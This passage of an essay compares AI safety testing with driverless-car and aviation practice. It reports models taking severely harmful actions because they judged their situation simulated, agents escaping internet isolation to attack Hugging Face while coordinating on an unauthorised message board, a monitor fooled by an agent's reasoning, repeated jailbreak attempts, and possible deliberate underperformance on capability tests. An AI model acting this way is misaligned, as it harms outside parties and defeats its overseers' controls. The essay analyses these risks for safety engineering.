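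Anthropic also recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In all of those runs, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. The percentages are hard to interpret because the model was right. Models that were reckless only when they believed they were in a simulation would do no damage if they were never wrong about it, but in two of the four real incidents the models mistook the internet for a simulation. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may bias models towards this mistake.

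Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the problem because none combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it has also asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and monitor runs live so that they can stop them. It also asks them to state boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "do not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

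These precautions would probably have prevented all four incidents, but a sealed environment can fail to contain a capable enough model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that in July got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised another company's systems. A developer of driverless cars can gather a lot of evidence before exposing the public to any risk, but testing the strongest models already exposes other people to risk, so the test needs its own hazard analysis and decision about whether to go ahead.

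### Users who want the model to fail

Some people try to make driverless cars fail. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods. But such people are rare among road users, so a crash rate measured over millions of miles is still a reasonable forecast of future crashes. An AI model's failure rate is much less stable, because an attacker can search for the inputs that cause failures and use only those.

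Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over types of harm and turns of conversation. An average like this reveals little about the risk from persistent attackers. If each attempt had an independent 11.1% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get at least one answer 69% of the time. Even with a refusal rate of 99.9%, someone who tried 1,000 times would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers learn from their failures. They also need the model to fail only on the type of harm they care about, which may be the type it refuses least often.

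This weakens every driving practice that relies on a failure rate, including the road-mile comparisons and the estimators for rare failures.

Aviation offers a partial answer because it treats safety and security separately. Engineers estimate how often an engine will fail. For a cockpit door, they assume an attack and test how much force the door withstands, rather than estimating how often passengers will attack it. Waymo's cybersecurity criterion also starts from what an attacker could do. An AI developer could report how many hours skilled testers needed to get past its safeguards for each type of harm, and repeat the tests after every update.

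The effort an attack requires would be a better measure than a refusal rate, but the comparison with aviation holds only for models that the developer hosts. A passenger who attacks a cockpit door gets very few attempts and will probably be arrested. A user can easily try thousands of prompts, though a developer that hosts the model can look for this pattern and close the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. Such a report can't show how many others went unnoticed. If the weights are public, an attacker can practise unobserved, and measuring the effort required only helps the developer estimate how soon an attack will succeed.

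### One fault in every copy

Car crashes are mostly separate events, though there are exceptions, such as the San Francisco blackout and the three Waymos that entered the same construction zone. Copies of an AI model, however, share every weakness, and agents can also influence one another. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part in July's attack on Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

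Shared faults make a clean record much less informative. Imagine 100,000 companies that each use an agent with a one in 1,000 chance per year of destroying the company's records. If the failures are independent, about 100 companies lose their records each year, and the developer soon notices. If one shared fault causes all the failures, the average is the same, but all the companies lose their records in one year in 1,000 and none do in the other years. The chance of ten clean years in a row is then 99%. The zero-failure bound still applies, but the unit of exposure is the year rather than the company-year, so 100,000 companies provide no more evidence than one.

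Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use common-cause analysis to look for such faults. They check whether supposedly separate safeguards share a power supply, a supplier or a design assumption. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, both will miss about one in 900.

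Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind when it ran one of its monitors, itself a Claude model, on the incident transcripts. When the monitor read the agent's reasoning along with its actions, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it too accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor caught the problem only because the agent had described the harm in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both incidents, though it would have required more computing and produced more false alarms.

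Common-cause analysis is therefore useful for AI, and developers can start on it now. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to identify the shared cause. For example, two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar training data, which a diagram of the system's components wouldn't show.

### Harm too large to average

A robotaxi fleet can cause some deaths and still be worth having if it prevents more. Any one crash is small next to the total, so it becomes clear fairly soon from the fleet's record whether it prevents more deaths than it causes. Suppose an AI service saves 10,000 lives a year but also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a billion people. On average it would kill ten times as many people as it saves. After ten years, though, there is a 99.9% chance that its record would be 100,000 lives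 saved and no disaster.

Neither a comparison with an average human nor a cautious rollout that only waits for harm to appear helps here. The main engineering response is to limit the severity of the worst outcome, so that the developer doesn't need an accurate estimate of its probability. A car's weight and speed already limit how much harm it can do. For an agent, a developer can restrict permissions, cap spending, keep backups out of the agent's reach, and prevent one instruction from reaching every copy at once. These limits work well when ordinary code enforces them and the agent can cause the harm only through a tool that the developer or customer controls.

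They work much less well for harmful knowledge, since a user who has obtained a weapon design can act on it anywhere. They are also hard to maintain inside an AI company, where a model that helps build its successor needs broad access to be useful. In those cases the developer has to show either that its safeguards withstand determined attackers or that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Evidence that the model lacks the ability comes from tests, and a model that recognises such a test might deliberately do badly.
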